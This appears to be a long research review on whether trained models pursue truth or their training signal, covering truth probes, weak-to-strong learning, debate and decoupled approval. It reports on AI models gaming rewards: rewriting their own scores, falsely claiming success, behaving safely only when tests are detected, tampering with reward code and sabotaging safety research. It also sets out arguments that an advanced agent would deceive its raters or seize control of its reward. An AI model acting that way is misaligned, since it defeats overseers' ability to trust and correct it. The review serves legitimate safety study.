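Mallen and colleagues scored the probes by *AUROC*, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5. On Bob's hard questions, a probe trained to follow his errors scored 0.53. A probe trained on correct labels and tested on Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best probe trained only on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, about 75% of the way from 0.53 to 0.87. When the training and test questions did not differ in difficulty, the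 best method closed 89% of the gap. The bias of this method was therefore mostly towards the truth.

A language model computes in successive layers, and the results depended on which layer the probe was applied to. Probes on middle layers tended to track the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to output. The researchers therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as at the best one. This method is similar to the penalty on downstream variables, and it helped in this case.

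Probes trained without labels did worse. *Contrast-consistent search* looks for a feature that gives a statement and its negation confident, opposite scores, as truth should. It closed 54% of the gap when it used only Alice's easy questions and 15% when it used everyone's, even though learning from unlabelled questions was supposed to be its advantage. A separate detector, trained on the model's normal activity on Alice's easy questions, distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. This detector could flag unusual behaviour in the model without being given any answers.

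These results are evidence against the view that a probe will always learn to copy the model's output. They are weaker evidence about evaluation simulators, because Bob's errors followed short rules that required no model of a person, and training on Alice's correct labels encouraged the models to keep computing the truth. The researchers also needed true answers to train most of the probes and to score all of them.

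### Tampered measurements and weak supervisors

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) uses a setup closer to the SmartVault. According to Mallen and colleagues, the researchers trained models on several measurements that stand in for an outcome, as sensor readings would for a theft. They then gave detection methods only cases where the measurements were accurate and tested whether the methods could still predict the outcome in other cases. In the SmartVault, a method would learn from robberies that the sensors recorded correctly, then judge robberies where somebody had tampered with the sensors.

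This design assumes that developers can identify some cases where the measurements are trustworthy, and that the researchers know the true outcome in all the others. Unlike the quirky models, these models were not trained on the true outcome. If a method fails, the model may have represented the answer in a form that the method missed, or it may never have computed the answer.

In OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a strong model was trained on labels from a weaker supervisor, and those labels could be wrong. The strong model could use the labels as a hint about the task and answer from its own knowledge, or it could learn to predict what the supervisor would say, including its mistakes. The dispute over those experiments was about how much the model did of each.

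In later theory, the balance depends partly on how much a strong student model disagrees with its weaker teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that on tasks with numerical answers, under certain assumptions, the student beats its teacher by at least the amount by which they disagree. If the teacher's error is 10 and the disagreement is 3, the student's error is at most 7. A student that copies its teacher perfectly has no guaranteed gain. The paper also warns, based on experiments with language models and smaller networks, that too much training makes the student overfit to weak supervision.

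The length of training is therefore part of the inductive bias. Christiano and colleagues likewise listed early stopping among the penalties on complexity. A developer who has true answers to some hard questions could stop when accuracy on them peaks. Knowing when to stop is harder with only the weak supervisor's labels, because a student that begins to copy the supervisor's mistakes looks like one that is still improving.

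### Stress tests in 2026

By 2026 researchers had two well-developed ways to avoid unreliable labels. *Easy-to-hard generalisation* trains on questions that people can answer and relies on the learner to apply the same rule to harder ones. *Unsupervised elicitation* uses no true labels and looks for answers that are consistent with one another. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that earlier tests made both methods look better than they are, because the usual test questions have definite answers, an even mix of true and false, and no feature that stands out more than truth.

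The team removed each of these conveniences in turn, using the Llama 3.1 language models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They trained the easy-to-hard probe only on statements about which of two numbers is larger.

In the first test, the model had to choose the correct solution to a school mathematics problem from two options. The researchers picked one solution at random and added a remark that some character agreed with it. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. When the researchers added extra punctuation instead, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy, and when they changed the grammatical tense, most stayed within 2. The researchers suggest that the model represents agreement more prominently than punctuation or tense, so methods are more likely to find agreement instead of truth.

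A set of political statements gave a clearer result. Each statement had one label for factual accuracy and another for political leaning, and the two were unrelated. When the prompt asked about accuracy, the answers from all but one kind of method still matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. These methods had found political leaning, a real and consistent feature of the statements, instead of the accuracy that the prompt asked about.

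The second test used sequences of computer commands, a few of them malicious. People who want to catch rare attacks will mostly have harmless examples to learn from, so the researchers made 99% or 100% of the training examples safe. The easy-to-hard probe had learned only to compare numbers, yet on the larger model it ranked malicious commands fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.87. On the smaller model, the same kind of probe reached only 0.67. No other method exceeded 0.75 on either model.

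Two unsupervised methods did as well as usual, or better, after training only on incorrect mathematical solutions, although in theory this should have removed the signal they rely on. They did much worse after training only on correct solutions.

The third test mixed mathematics with political claims about what ought to happen, which have no agreed answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the political claims. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in a method's scores came from the mathematics, where about 50% means similar confidence on both. The share was below 60% for every method, including some that were good at the mathematics itself. Users could not have told from the scores which questions the model could answer.

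The team also tried combining many probes, and training a probe on labelled easy questions and unlabelled hard ones together. Both methods helped in some cases, but not reliably. The team did not test weak-to-strong training or methods that retrain the whole model, and the mixture of school mathematics and politics was artificial enough that some methods could separate the two by source. Larger models and other methods might do better, but the results make it hard to argue that truth is always the most prominent feature inside a network.

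### From known answers to unknown ones

All these experiments measure success against answers that the researchers had but did not give the method, though the unsupervised probes did get some help from them. Contrast-consistent search finds a feature with two ends but does not identify which end means "true", so Canavan and colleagues chose the end that scored better on the true labels. Mallen and colleagues explain that they could not work in fields where experts struggle, because they would have had no way to measure progress.

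Success on these tests can show that a method did not simply copy a careless evaluator. But a method that copied a well-informed evaluator would also pass, because well-informed people can do the sums and recognise the malicious commands.

Success on questions with known answers is still evidence about inductive bias, and so about questions whose answers are unknown. If probes trained on easy questions keep finding the truth on hard ones, across many tasks and models, it becomes more reasonable to expect the same on the next task. Some results support this expectation. For example, Mallen and colleagues' probes closed more of the gap when the underlying model was more capable, and the probe trained on comparing numbers also worked better on the larger Llama. There is less reason to expect success when the next task is less like the previous ones. People have concepts for sums, shell commands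 and the capitals of provinces. The counterexamples of Christiano and colleagues concern predictors whose concepts are far from human ones, where translation would be hardest, and none of these tests covers that case.

Test failures are easier to apply to actual use than successes. If a method mistakes political leaning for accuracy when the answers are known, developers have no reason to trust it when the answers are unknown. In actual use, the same mistake would produce no visible error, and Canavan and colleagues warn that such a failure could go unnoticed until it caused serious harm.

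Probes may sooner be ready for a less demanding use, which is flagging questions for developers to investigate. Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the model's own answers or human judgement, as long as its errors fall on different questions. Developers could then investigate wherever the sources disagree. However, they can measure how much the errors overlap only on questions with known answers, and a feature that misleads both the probe and the people would produce no disagreement.

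## When the learner can influence its own labels

A clerk who writes "7" for every 1 with a long upstroke makes the same mistakes whatever the learner does. Other evaluators can be affected by the learner. A language model writes the answers that people rate, and a model that writes code may run on the same computer as the program that scores it. Such a learner can influence its labels in four ways:

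1. It can change the evaluator's judgement, for example when a persuasive argument leads a rater to approve a wrong answer.
2. It can change the record, so that the evaluator judges correctly but a different number reaches the training algorithm.
3. It can shape which cases get labels. Every label may then be true, but the labelled cases give a misleading picture of the rest.
4. It can behave differently when it recognises training. The labels then describe its behaviour in training accurately but miss what it does elsewhere.

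Only the first two violate the assumption that the labels are correct. The other two can produce a learner that the developers did not want even if every label is correct.

### How rewards alone can produce influence

Suppose a model answers questions in two styles. Its plain answers are right 70% of the time and its elaborate ones 50%. Before training, it gives an elaborate answer 1% of the time. The developers estimate each style's average rating from the answers that people have labelled. They then train the model to earn high ratings, with a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour. If training finds the best balance between the two, the result is

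odds of an elaborate answer after training = odds before × *e*<sup>(*r*<sub>E</sub> − *r*<sub>P</sub>)/β</sup>,

where *r*<sub>E</sub> and *r*<sub>P</sub> are the average rewards for elaborate and plain answers, and β is the weight of the penalty. The table uses β = 0.05.

| What happens to the wrong elaborate answers | Average reward, plain | Average reward, elaborate | Elaborate answers after training |
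|---|---|---|---|
| The rater rejects them | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.02% |
| They persuade the rater, who approves them | 0.7 | 1.0 | 80% |
| The rater rejects them, but their layout makes the software record an approval | 0.7 | 1.0 | 80% |
| They are so tangled that the rater skips them | 0.7 | 1.0 | 80% |

The last three rows correspond to the first three routes. In each row, training lowers the model's accuracy from about 70% to 54%. In the last row, accuracy falls even though every label is true, because elaborate answers are labeled only when they are correct.

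The formula includes the rewards and the starting odds, but not the model's knowledge or goals. So a model that wrote tangled answers by accident would change as much as one that wrote them to avoid being checked. Occasional tangled answers are enough, but there must be some, because training cannot reinforce behaviour that never occurs.

The fourth route also needs a cue that differs between training and ordinary use, but the cue can be trivial. If all the training questions were in formal English, a model could learn to answer formal questions carefully and other questions carelessly, without detecting that it was in training.

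### Loopholes that models found by themselves

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* (2026) describes experiments on several of these routes. A team led by Pin-Yu Chen built four training games, each with a deliberate loophole, and used reinforcement learning to train a range of language models on them. Nearly all of the models learned to cheat without being told to.

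Two of the games let a model affect the record of its own performance. In one, models submitted code in a file that also had a field for their score, and they learned to change the score instead of solving the task. In the other, models answered a question and then reported whether their answer was right. Auditors checked some of these reports, but when audits were rare, models learned to report success whether or not they had succeeded.

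Simple arithmetic explains why the frequency of audits matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with a wrong answer gets 1 point for an undetected claim of success, loses 4 points if an auditor catches it, and gets nothing for admitting the error. If auditors check a fraction *a* of the reports, a false claim is worth on average

(1 − *a*) × 1 − *a* × 4 = 1 − 5*a*.

False claims therefore pay whenever the auditors check fewer than a fifth of the reports.

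A third game tested the fourth route. Harmful and harmless requests came in different writing styles, and models learned to behave safely when a request was written in the style of a test and unsafely when it was written in the style of everyday use. IBM Research compares this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which ran cleaner during inspections. The outcomes are more alike than the causes, because Volkswagen's engineers knew what an inspection was, while the models relied on surface features such as style.

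In the remaining game, a formula scored summaries by how many words they shared with a reference text. The models could not influence the formula. They learned to write summaries that scored well but were less useful to readers, so the game shows the effect of a poor proxy, not of influence.

In the self-grading and writing-style games, models found the loophole by chance, were rewarded for using it, and then used it more and more, as in the two-style example. Models that had learned one loophole also tended to find others faster, and a "student" model trained on a cheating model's output cheated more too. IBM Research reports that cheating often increased alongside real improvement at the task, which makes the cheating easy to overlook. Since the researchers planted every loophole, we can't infer from the games how common such loopholes are in ordinary training.

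### True comparisons that teach a bias

The third route is the least obvious, because nobody has to make a mistake. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people usually compare answers that the model itself wrote, so the model determines their options. Each comparison records which answer was better, but not why. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) tested what happens when a model's better answers also share an unwanted feature.

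They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to respond in two ways to any prompt containing the words "can you". About half the time it was to give a good answer that mentioned "AI", and the rest of the time a poor answer that did not. They then gave it standard preference training. The model wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a training pair.

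When GPT-4.1 compared pairs of answers, only the preferred answer mentioned "AI" in 41.21% of pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.12%. The figures for human raters were similar, at 36.05% and 1.31%. GPT-4.1 was not favouring the word itself, since it chose the answer without "AI" 79.4% of the time when two answers had similar content. The preferred answers were generally better, so the comparisons were correct in the sense that mattered to the raters.

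A reward model trained on these comparisons learned to favour the word anyway, scoring the answer with "AI" higher in 76.9% of pairs with otherwise similar content. Two common training methods then raised the share of answers mentioning "AI" from 19.4% to 100%.

The effect also appeared without any change to the model's weights. In *best-of-N sampling*, the model writes *N* answers and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. If a share *p* of the answers has the bias and a biased answer always scores higher than an unbiased one, the program keeps an unbiased answer only when all *N* are unbiased. The chance of a biased result is then 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. Hahm and colleagues ran a version in which the model mixed biased and unbiased answers regardless of the prompt, and the results came fairly close to this formula.

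| Answers to choose from | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased results if biased answers always win | 45.4% | 70.2% | 91.1% | 99.2% | over 99.9% |
| Biased results observed | 45.4% | 65.0% | 81.6% | 93.6% | 97.2% |

The researchers tried four independent reward models as replacements. All four preferred answers without "AI" when the content was similar, but the bias still grew because the biased answers were better in other ways. Even when they were only slightly better, the bias grew from 11.0% with one answer to 33.2% with sixteen. It did not grow when the two kinds of answer were equally good.

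The comparisons could also pass the bias to other models. Qwen3-4B had no link between quality and the word "AI", but after the researchers trained it on rewards learned from the biased comparisons, its share of answers with the word rose from 10.0% to 21.4%. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share rose from 11.0% to 15.0%. In a separate test with best-of-N sampling, the bias grew when only 5% of the comparisons carried it. More worrying traits, including sexism, promotion of particular brands and talk of self-preservation, grew similarly.

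Despite the name "alignment tampering", this model did not need a plan, because the researchers built the link between quality and bias into it. They say it remains an open question whether such a link arises in ordinary training. The experiment does show that a trait can spread through correct comparisons if it accompanies good work. A learner could deliberately preserve a trait in the same way, by doing its best work only when it displayed that trait.

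### The argument that an advanced agent would control its reward

A learner that influences its labels by accident will use only the kinds of influence that training has already rewarded, while one that pursues the signal can look for new kinds. This is the third question raised at the start of the report, which was whether a learner that can represent both the truth and the signal pursues the truth or the signal.

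In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would pursue the reward signal. They consider an idealised agent that must learn its goal from what it observes. In their main example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 that shows how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward.

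Two hypotheses explain every reward the agent has received. The reward could equal the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with "1" written on it in front of the camera. If it gets a reward of 1 while the box shows something else, the first hypothesis is wrong. The test cannot support the first hypothesis over the second, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera. Everitt and colleagues' impossibility result concerned a learner that could not find out which rewards were true, whereas this agent learns how to get the signal without the thing the signal was supposed to indicate.

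The full argument has six premises, which can be paraphrased as follows:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does, so it will think of the one about the camera.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no large inductive bias towards the goal that its designers intended.
4. A test of the two hypotheses costs little, whichever is true.
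5. If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in any game that it is possible to win.

The first four premises lead the agent to test the camera hypothesis and then act on the result. Suppose it thinks the hypothesis has only a 1% chance of being true. It expects 10,000 more rounds, with a reward of 0.6 per round for doing what people want and 1 per round for covering the camera if the hypothesis is true. The test costs at most one round's reward. Its expected benefit is

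1% × (1 − 0.6) × 10,000 = 40 points,

so the agent runs the test. The last two premises concern what happens when people try to stop it. They imply that the agent could probably find a way to secure its reward and defeat their attempts to take back control. Since something might always interrupt the reward, it would keep finding uses for more resources to protect it. The University of Oxford's summary of the paper describes the end result as an agent that outcompetes people for energy and leaves them none for growing food.

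The argument depends heavily on the third premise. If the agent in the example had given the camera hypothesis a 0.01% chance, the expected benefit of the test would have been 0.4 points, and the test might not have been worthwhile. A strong enough bias towards the intended goal could therefore keep the agent from ever checking. Nobody knows how to guarantee such a bias, but the experiments with probes suggest that training does not always favour the signal over the truth. An agent that planned further ahead would need a stronger bias, because the expected benefit grows with the number of rounds.

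Most current systems could not come close to satisfying the fifth and sixth premises, and Cohen and colleagues apply them only to much more advanced agents. The argument also assumes an agent that already plans to get as much reward as it can, under its best hypothesis about what reward is, and does not show that training a neural network would produce such an agent.

### The argument that training favours approval over honesty

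Ajeya Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, starts from the training process instead. She imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex on many difficult tasks, using human feedback and other measures of performance. Her conclusion depends on the assumptions that AI companies keep building the most powerful models they can, that this kind of training is enough to make models that can do advanced science by themselves, and that companies take only basic and obvious precautions against a takeover. She adopts the first and third assumptions to see what would happen without further measures, not because she believes them.

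Alex comes to understand its own training well because it works with people, reads what they have written about machine learning, and does research on models like itself. Cotra compares it to a student who knows how a professor's politics affect essay grades. Since the people who rate Alex make systematic mistakes, it will sometimes know that a false answer would earn more reward than a true one. In her example, if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s and Alex had discovered that the Earth goes around the Sun, it would probably have earned more reward by hiding or softening the discovery.

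Cotra calls the resulting strategy "playing the training game". The model makes its behaviour look as good as possible to the people in charge, and disregards what they want whenever doing so would earn more reward. Much of the time, this means doing excellent, honest work. She grants that a model that only told its raters what they wanted to hear would do limited harm, as flattering employees and advertisers do. She worries that once people could no longer follow the model's work and had to reward it for crude results such as profits, the model might earn the most reward by taking control of the rewards.

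More careful raters would change which deceptions succeed, but Alex would still have an incentive to deceive as long as it could see that dishonesty earned more reward than honesty in some training situations. If no such situations remained, honesty and the training game would earn the same reward, and which one Alex learned would depend on inductive bias, as it does with perfect labels. If the developers later caught Alex misbehaving and penalised it, the penalty might teach it to avoid only the misbehaviour that people could catch.

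The weakest step in this argument is the inference that a model that gets more reward by misleading its raters on certain questions will adopt a general strategy of seeking approval. It can mislead them on only those questions, just as an honest reporter can copy an evaluator's few recurring mistakes. Cotra replies that it would be "dangerous and brittle" to expect training to be powerful enough to produce such a capable model and yet leave that model with a strategy that predictably gets less reward. This reply is persuasive when dishonesty often increases reward, but less so when it does in only a handful of cases.

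### Whether reward becomes the goal

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a learner will not come to want reward just because training uses it. He calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. A learner that scores highly need not be a reward optimiser, because one that only wants to do the task will also score highly.

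Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press makes the robot more likely to repeat whatever computations led to the action, such as recognising a can and moving an arm towards it. If none of those computations concerned the button, the press does not create a desire for button presses. If the robot later learns that the button changes how it behaves, it would have a reason not to press it, because doing so could train it to stop collecting rubbish.

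Turner argues that selecting learners for high reward need not produce one that wants reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced people who want food, friends and many other things. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal in every training game is the only red object, training favours learners that seek red objects as much as learners that seek reward. The theorems that guarantee the highest possible reward do not show otherwise, because they assume that the learner tries everything. A person can avoid becoming addicted to an extremely rewarding drug by never trying it.

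This is a good objection to any argument that treats reward-seeking as true by definition, but it is weaker against an argument that gives a mechanism for it. Turner limited his claim to policy-gradient methods, which are training algorithms that use reward only to adjust the learner's tendencies. Other systems predict the reward of each possible plan and choose the plan with the highest prediction. Those systems are designed to seek reward, and they are much closer to the agent that Cohen and colleagues describe.

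Unlike the robot, language models have read about rewards, graders and AI systems that cheat before reinforcement learning begins. A thought such as "the grader will like this" can therefore occur early in training, and a reward can reinforce it along with everything else that led to the answer. Turner noted in 2022 that he had not analysed this case. He has since accepted the point and now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did then, though he still expects that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

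Others reply that the reason for seeking reward hardly matters. Someone who wants the highest score in a video game will plan to raise it, whether out of pride or for a prize. Cohen has argued that his conclusion holds for any agent that deliberately pursues reward, whatever its deeper reason. In a remark Turner quotes in the essay, Quintin Pope suggests that the robot might want control of the button to stop people from changing what it values. Cotra likewise expects a model with some other long-term goal to cooperate during training and seek control later. So even if Turner is right that reward is rarely the final goal, a capable learner with different goals could still have a reason to interfere with its labels.

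The two sides also disagree about how to interpret cheating by current models. In a review of Turner's essay, Olli Järviniemi cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating on programming tests as an example of reward-seeking, though he agrees that such behaviour is compatible with the essay's main point. Turner calls the cheating *specification gaming*, which means satisfying the stated task in an unintended way. For example, a model that writes the expected outputs into its program passes the tests without doing the work. To find out whether it was seeking the reward itself, researchers would have to offer it a choice between passing the tests and receiving a reward without passing them. In ordinary training the two nearly always come together, so cheating alone does not show which one the model was seeking.

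### Evidence from models that cheated

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether minor cheating leads to tampering. The researchers trained a version of Claude on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious misbehaviour, starting with agreement with a user's political views. They then gave it a task in which it could edit code that appeared to calculate its reward. It edited this code in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. As Hahm and colleagues point out, the files it edited were not used in its actual training.

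Turner thinks the low rate supports his view, because the model left its reward alone in almost every trial, even after a series of training tasks that taught it to cheat. But the model had never been trained on this kind of tampering, so even a few cases show that learning to cheat in one way can lead a model to cheat in another. In a real training run, each successful attempt would earn a high reward and make the next attempt more likely. A rate far below 1% can then be enough to start this reinforcement, as the 1% of elaborate answers was in the two-style example.

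Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) examined what else a model learns when cheating succeeds. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks with known loopholes that Anthropic had used to train its own models. The model learned to cheat and also behaved worse in unrelated tests, in one of which it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

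This last result is hard to explain by rewards alone, because cheating earned the same reward under both sets of instructions, yet the resulting models behaved very differently elsewhere. It fits Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever led to the action, since a model that cheats with permission may be following instructions, while one that cheats without permission is breaking them. The outcome is less reassuring, because the model trained without permission to cheat became more dangerous whether or not reward was its goal.

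In a more extreme case in July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked rather than steal the answers.

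An agent might study the scorer because it wants a high score for its own sake, because it wants to complete the task and is unsure what counts as success, or because it learned in training that knowledge of the scorer usually helps. The incident therefore does not settle the dispute over what such agents ultimately want, but it weakens the assumption that a learner will treat its evaluator as a fixed part of the world, because these agents looked outside their assigned task for information about the scorer.

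## What would keep labels correct against a capable system

Careful checking can largely satisfy the three conditions of the correct-label assumption when the only threats are tired evaluators and software bugs. Each condition is harder to meet when the learner is more capable than its evaluator. The verdict must be true even for answers the evaluator could not have worked out alone. The record of that verdict, and the copy the training algorithm reads, must stay accurate even if the learner can access them.

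### Approval and correctness

A leading plan for making very capable AI safe is to have AI systems do much of the research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that this could fail badly even if the systems are not trying to sabotage the work. Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem, are *crisp*, meaning that experts agree on whether someone has succeeded. Others, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a future AI system, are *fuzzy*. A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. For example, people can't say exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but they recognise one when they see it. The problem is *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear criteria for success and which people judge with systematic errors.

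On these tasks, approval does not show that an answer is correct, and training on approval changes which errors remain. In a hypothetical example, a model writes 1,000 research reports, of which 800 are correct, 150 contain an error that reviewers notice, and 50 contain one that they miss. The reviewers approve 850 reports, and about 6% of those are wrong. Training then removes every noticeable error, correcting half of them and replacing the other half with errors that reviewers miss. The reviewers now approve all 1,000 reports, and 12.5% of those are wrong, even though the model writes more correct reports than before.

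An AI may also make mistakes that people don't think to look for. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent writes a test of whether another model is secretly pursuing its own goals, and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model under test could then detect from the filename that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not check for it.

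Human research also contains errors, and science has progressed anyway. Physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible "aether" until experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues respond to this objection by arguing that such corrections depend on later evidence. If a safety assessment is wrong, developers may release a dangerous system before that evidence arrives. This reply applies only where a mistake could do great harm before anyone noticed it. The argument also doesn't show that approved work is usually wrong, only that developers cannot tell from approval how often it is wrong.

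### Debate and AI-assisted evaluation

In debate, two AI systems argue about an answer and a person decides who is right. This is meant to make the judge's verdicts more accurate than they would be without the debate. Suppose an AI presents a calculation of 1,000 steps with a mistake in step 617, and the judge has no time to check every step. An opposing AI says that the mistake is between steps 601 and 700, then narrows it to steps 611 to 620, and finally to step 617. At each stage the defender must commit to the intermediate results. The judge checks only the final step identified, and the opponent wins if it is wrong. Both systems earn reward for winning, which gives the opponent a reason to look for mistakes and the defender a reason to avoid them.

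Other forms of AI-assisted evaluation have a helper point out flaws, or split a task into parts for people to judge separately. All of them assume that some AI in the process can find the flaws and has a reason to reveal them, that people can judge the parts correctly, and that the verdict on the whole follows from the verdicts on the parts.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the last two assumptions hold for fuzzy research tasks. One part of a safety assessment might be deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about another, and experts could disagree about that too. Splitting the task would still help if people judged the parts more reliably than the whole.

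Recombining the parts is also difficult when they share a weakness. If ten independent papers each halve the odds that a new system is secretly pursuing its own goals, they lower the probability from 50% to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how such systems behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence, the probability is about 5%. That is some 50 times higher, even though all the results were reported correctly. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing forms of debate have no satisfactory way to handle such shared weaknesses.

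Theorists have tried to design debate rules that provably lead to the right verdict. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that one such set of rules, the prover-estimator protocol, extends debate to more kinds of problem but guarantees good results only on average. That guarantee is less reassuring when a capable learner can steer towards the cases where the protocol fails.

Experiments suggest that debate can help, depending on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance. According to the study, measuring the effect of debate itself requires adjusting for what the judges already believed, and these figures do not include that adjustment.

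The gap in ability between the supervisor and the system also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which studies debate as a source of training labels, cites earlier experiments with four kinds of game. Debate did best of the methods tested at a given skill gap, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) had a weaker model judge a stronger one during training. The judge's performance stayed stable, but the stronger model's accuracy levelled off below what training on automatically checked answers could achieve. The researchers still expect models trained through debate to learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict what the debaters can do. Their judge and debaters also had similar designs and training data, so people judging a far more capable system might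 face different problems.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) tried to build a full safety argument on debate and concluded that the argument was "not strong with current techniques". The later experiments support the claim that debate improves on some unaided judgements, but they fall far short of showing that it guarantees true verdicts.

### The helper as a target

If an AI helper supplies the training signal, the learner can earn reward by finding the helper's mistakes. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that this threatens most plans for training safe AI, because all current machine-learning systems make mistakes that an opponent can exploit. Even superhuman skill may not prevent such exploitation. Researchers trained a program that won 97% of its games against KataGo, a Go program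 that plays better than any person, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

FAR.AI gives subjective ratings of the risk that the learner will exploit the helper. It rates the risk as high for debate and learned reward models, because exploiting the helper is part of what training rewards in both. It rates the risk as lower for a helper that only inspects the finished model, and for training a model to imitate people, though imitation reaches only about human ability. People can correct a helper's mistakes when they notice them, but the learner may find new ones faster than people can fix them. A helper also gives no protection in cases that fool both it and the person it assists.

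The helper is more likely to miss the same faulty programs as a person if it learned from that person. Suppose each misses one faulty program in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one faulty program in 100 gets past both. If developers trained the helper on the person's verdicts, it may miss the same programs as the person, in which case one in ten still gets through. Either way, training can push a learner towards writing the faulty programs that both miss.

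The method is circular because developers want the helper to make up for people's unreliable verdicts, but they need reliable verdicts to train it and to measure how often it is wrong. They can get some reliable verdicts from questions whose answers can be checked another way. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can judge but non-experts cannot, then testing whether a helper brings the non-experts closer to the experts' answers. As with the probes, though, success on questions with known answers would not guarantee success on tasks that no expert can judge.

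### Decoupled approval

Even a perfect judge can't keep labels correct if the learner can change what gets recorded. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, by Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, applies the idea of getting feedback about one situation from another. At each step, the learner randomly chooses an action to take and, separately but with the same probabilities, an action to ask about. The evaluator rates the action asked about, including its long-term consequences, and training uses the rating to make that action more or less likely.

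A person could provide the same protection more simply by rating every action before the learner takes it, so that no action could affect its own rating. But someone would have to be present at every step. Decoupling avoids that requirement because tampering may affect a rating but has no special connection to the question the evaluator is answering.

In an example adapted from the paper, a learner can either work or tamper. The evaluator rates working 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to the recorded rating.

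| Action taken | Action asked about | True rating | Recorded rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| work | work | 1 | 1 |
| work | tamper | 0 | 0 |
| tamper | work | 1 | 11 |
| tamper | tamper | 0 | 10 |

In ordinary training, feedback is always about the action taken, so only the first and last rows occur. Tampering earns 10 and working earns 1, so the learner learns to tamper.

With decoupling, all four rows occur. If the learner tampers 20% of the time, the average bonus is 2 whichever action the question concerns. The average recorded rating is therefore 1 + 2 = 3 for questions about working and 0 + 2 = 2 for questions about tampering. If the learner tampers 90% of the time, the averages are 10 and 9. However often it tampers, the average rating for working is higher by 1, which is working's true advantage.

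The same cancellation appears in the formula for training. Let π(*k*) be the probability of asking about action *k*, δ(*k*) its true rating and *c* the bonus. The average change to the learner's weights is proportional to

E[(δ(*k*) + *c*) ∇log π(*k*)] = E[δ(*k*) ∇log π(*k*)] + E[*c*] × E[∇log π(*k*)],

where E means the average and ∇log π(*k*) is the direction in which the weights must move to make action *k* more likely. The bonus can stand in a separate factor because it is independent of the question. The last factor is zero, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and cannot all rise together. The bonus therefore has no effect on average, however large it is, and the evaluator does not need to notice the tampering.

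The result changes if the bonus depends on the question. Suppose tampering installs a filter that adds 10 only to ratings of tampering. Questions about working then bring an average rating of 1, and questions about tampering bring an average of 10*p*, where *p* is the chance that the learner tampers. Training favours the action with the higher average, and the two are equal when *p* is 10%. In this example, training therefore makes tampering rarer if *p* starts below 10% and more common if it starts above.

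Uesato and colleagues assume that the bonus doesn't depend on the question, and accept that this assumption is too strong for many real settings. They suggest that decoupling might still work if self-promoting actions are rare enough, but do not prove it. Decoupling also can't help when asking for a rating corrupts the rating. A person has to read a persuasive answer to rate it, and may be persuaded even if the model never sends that answer to a user.

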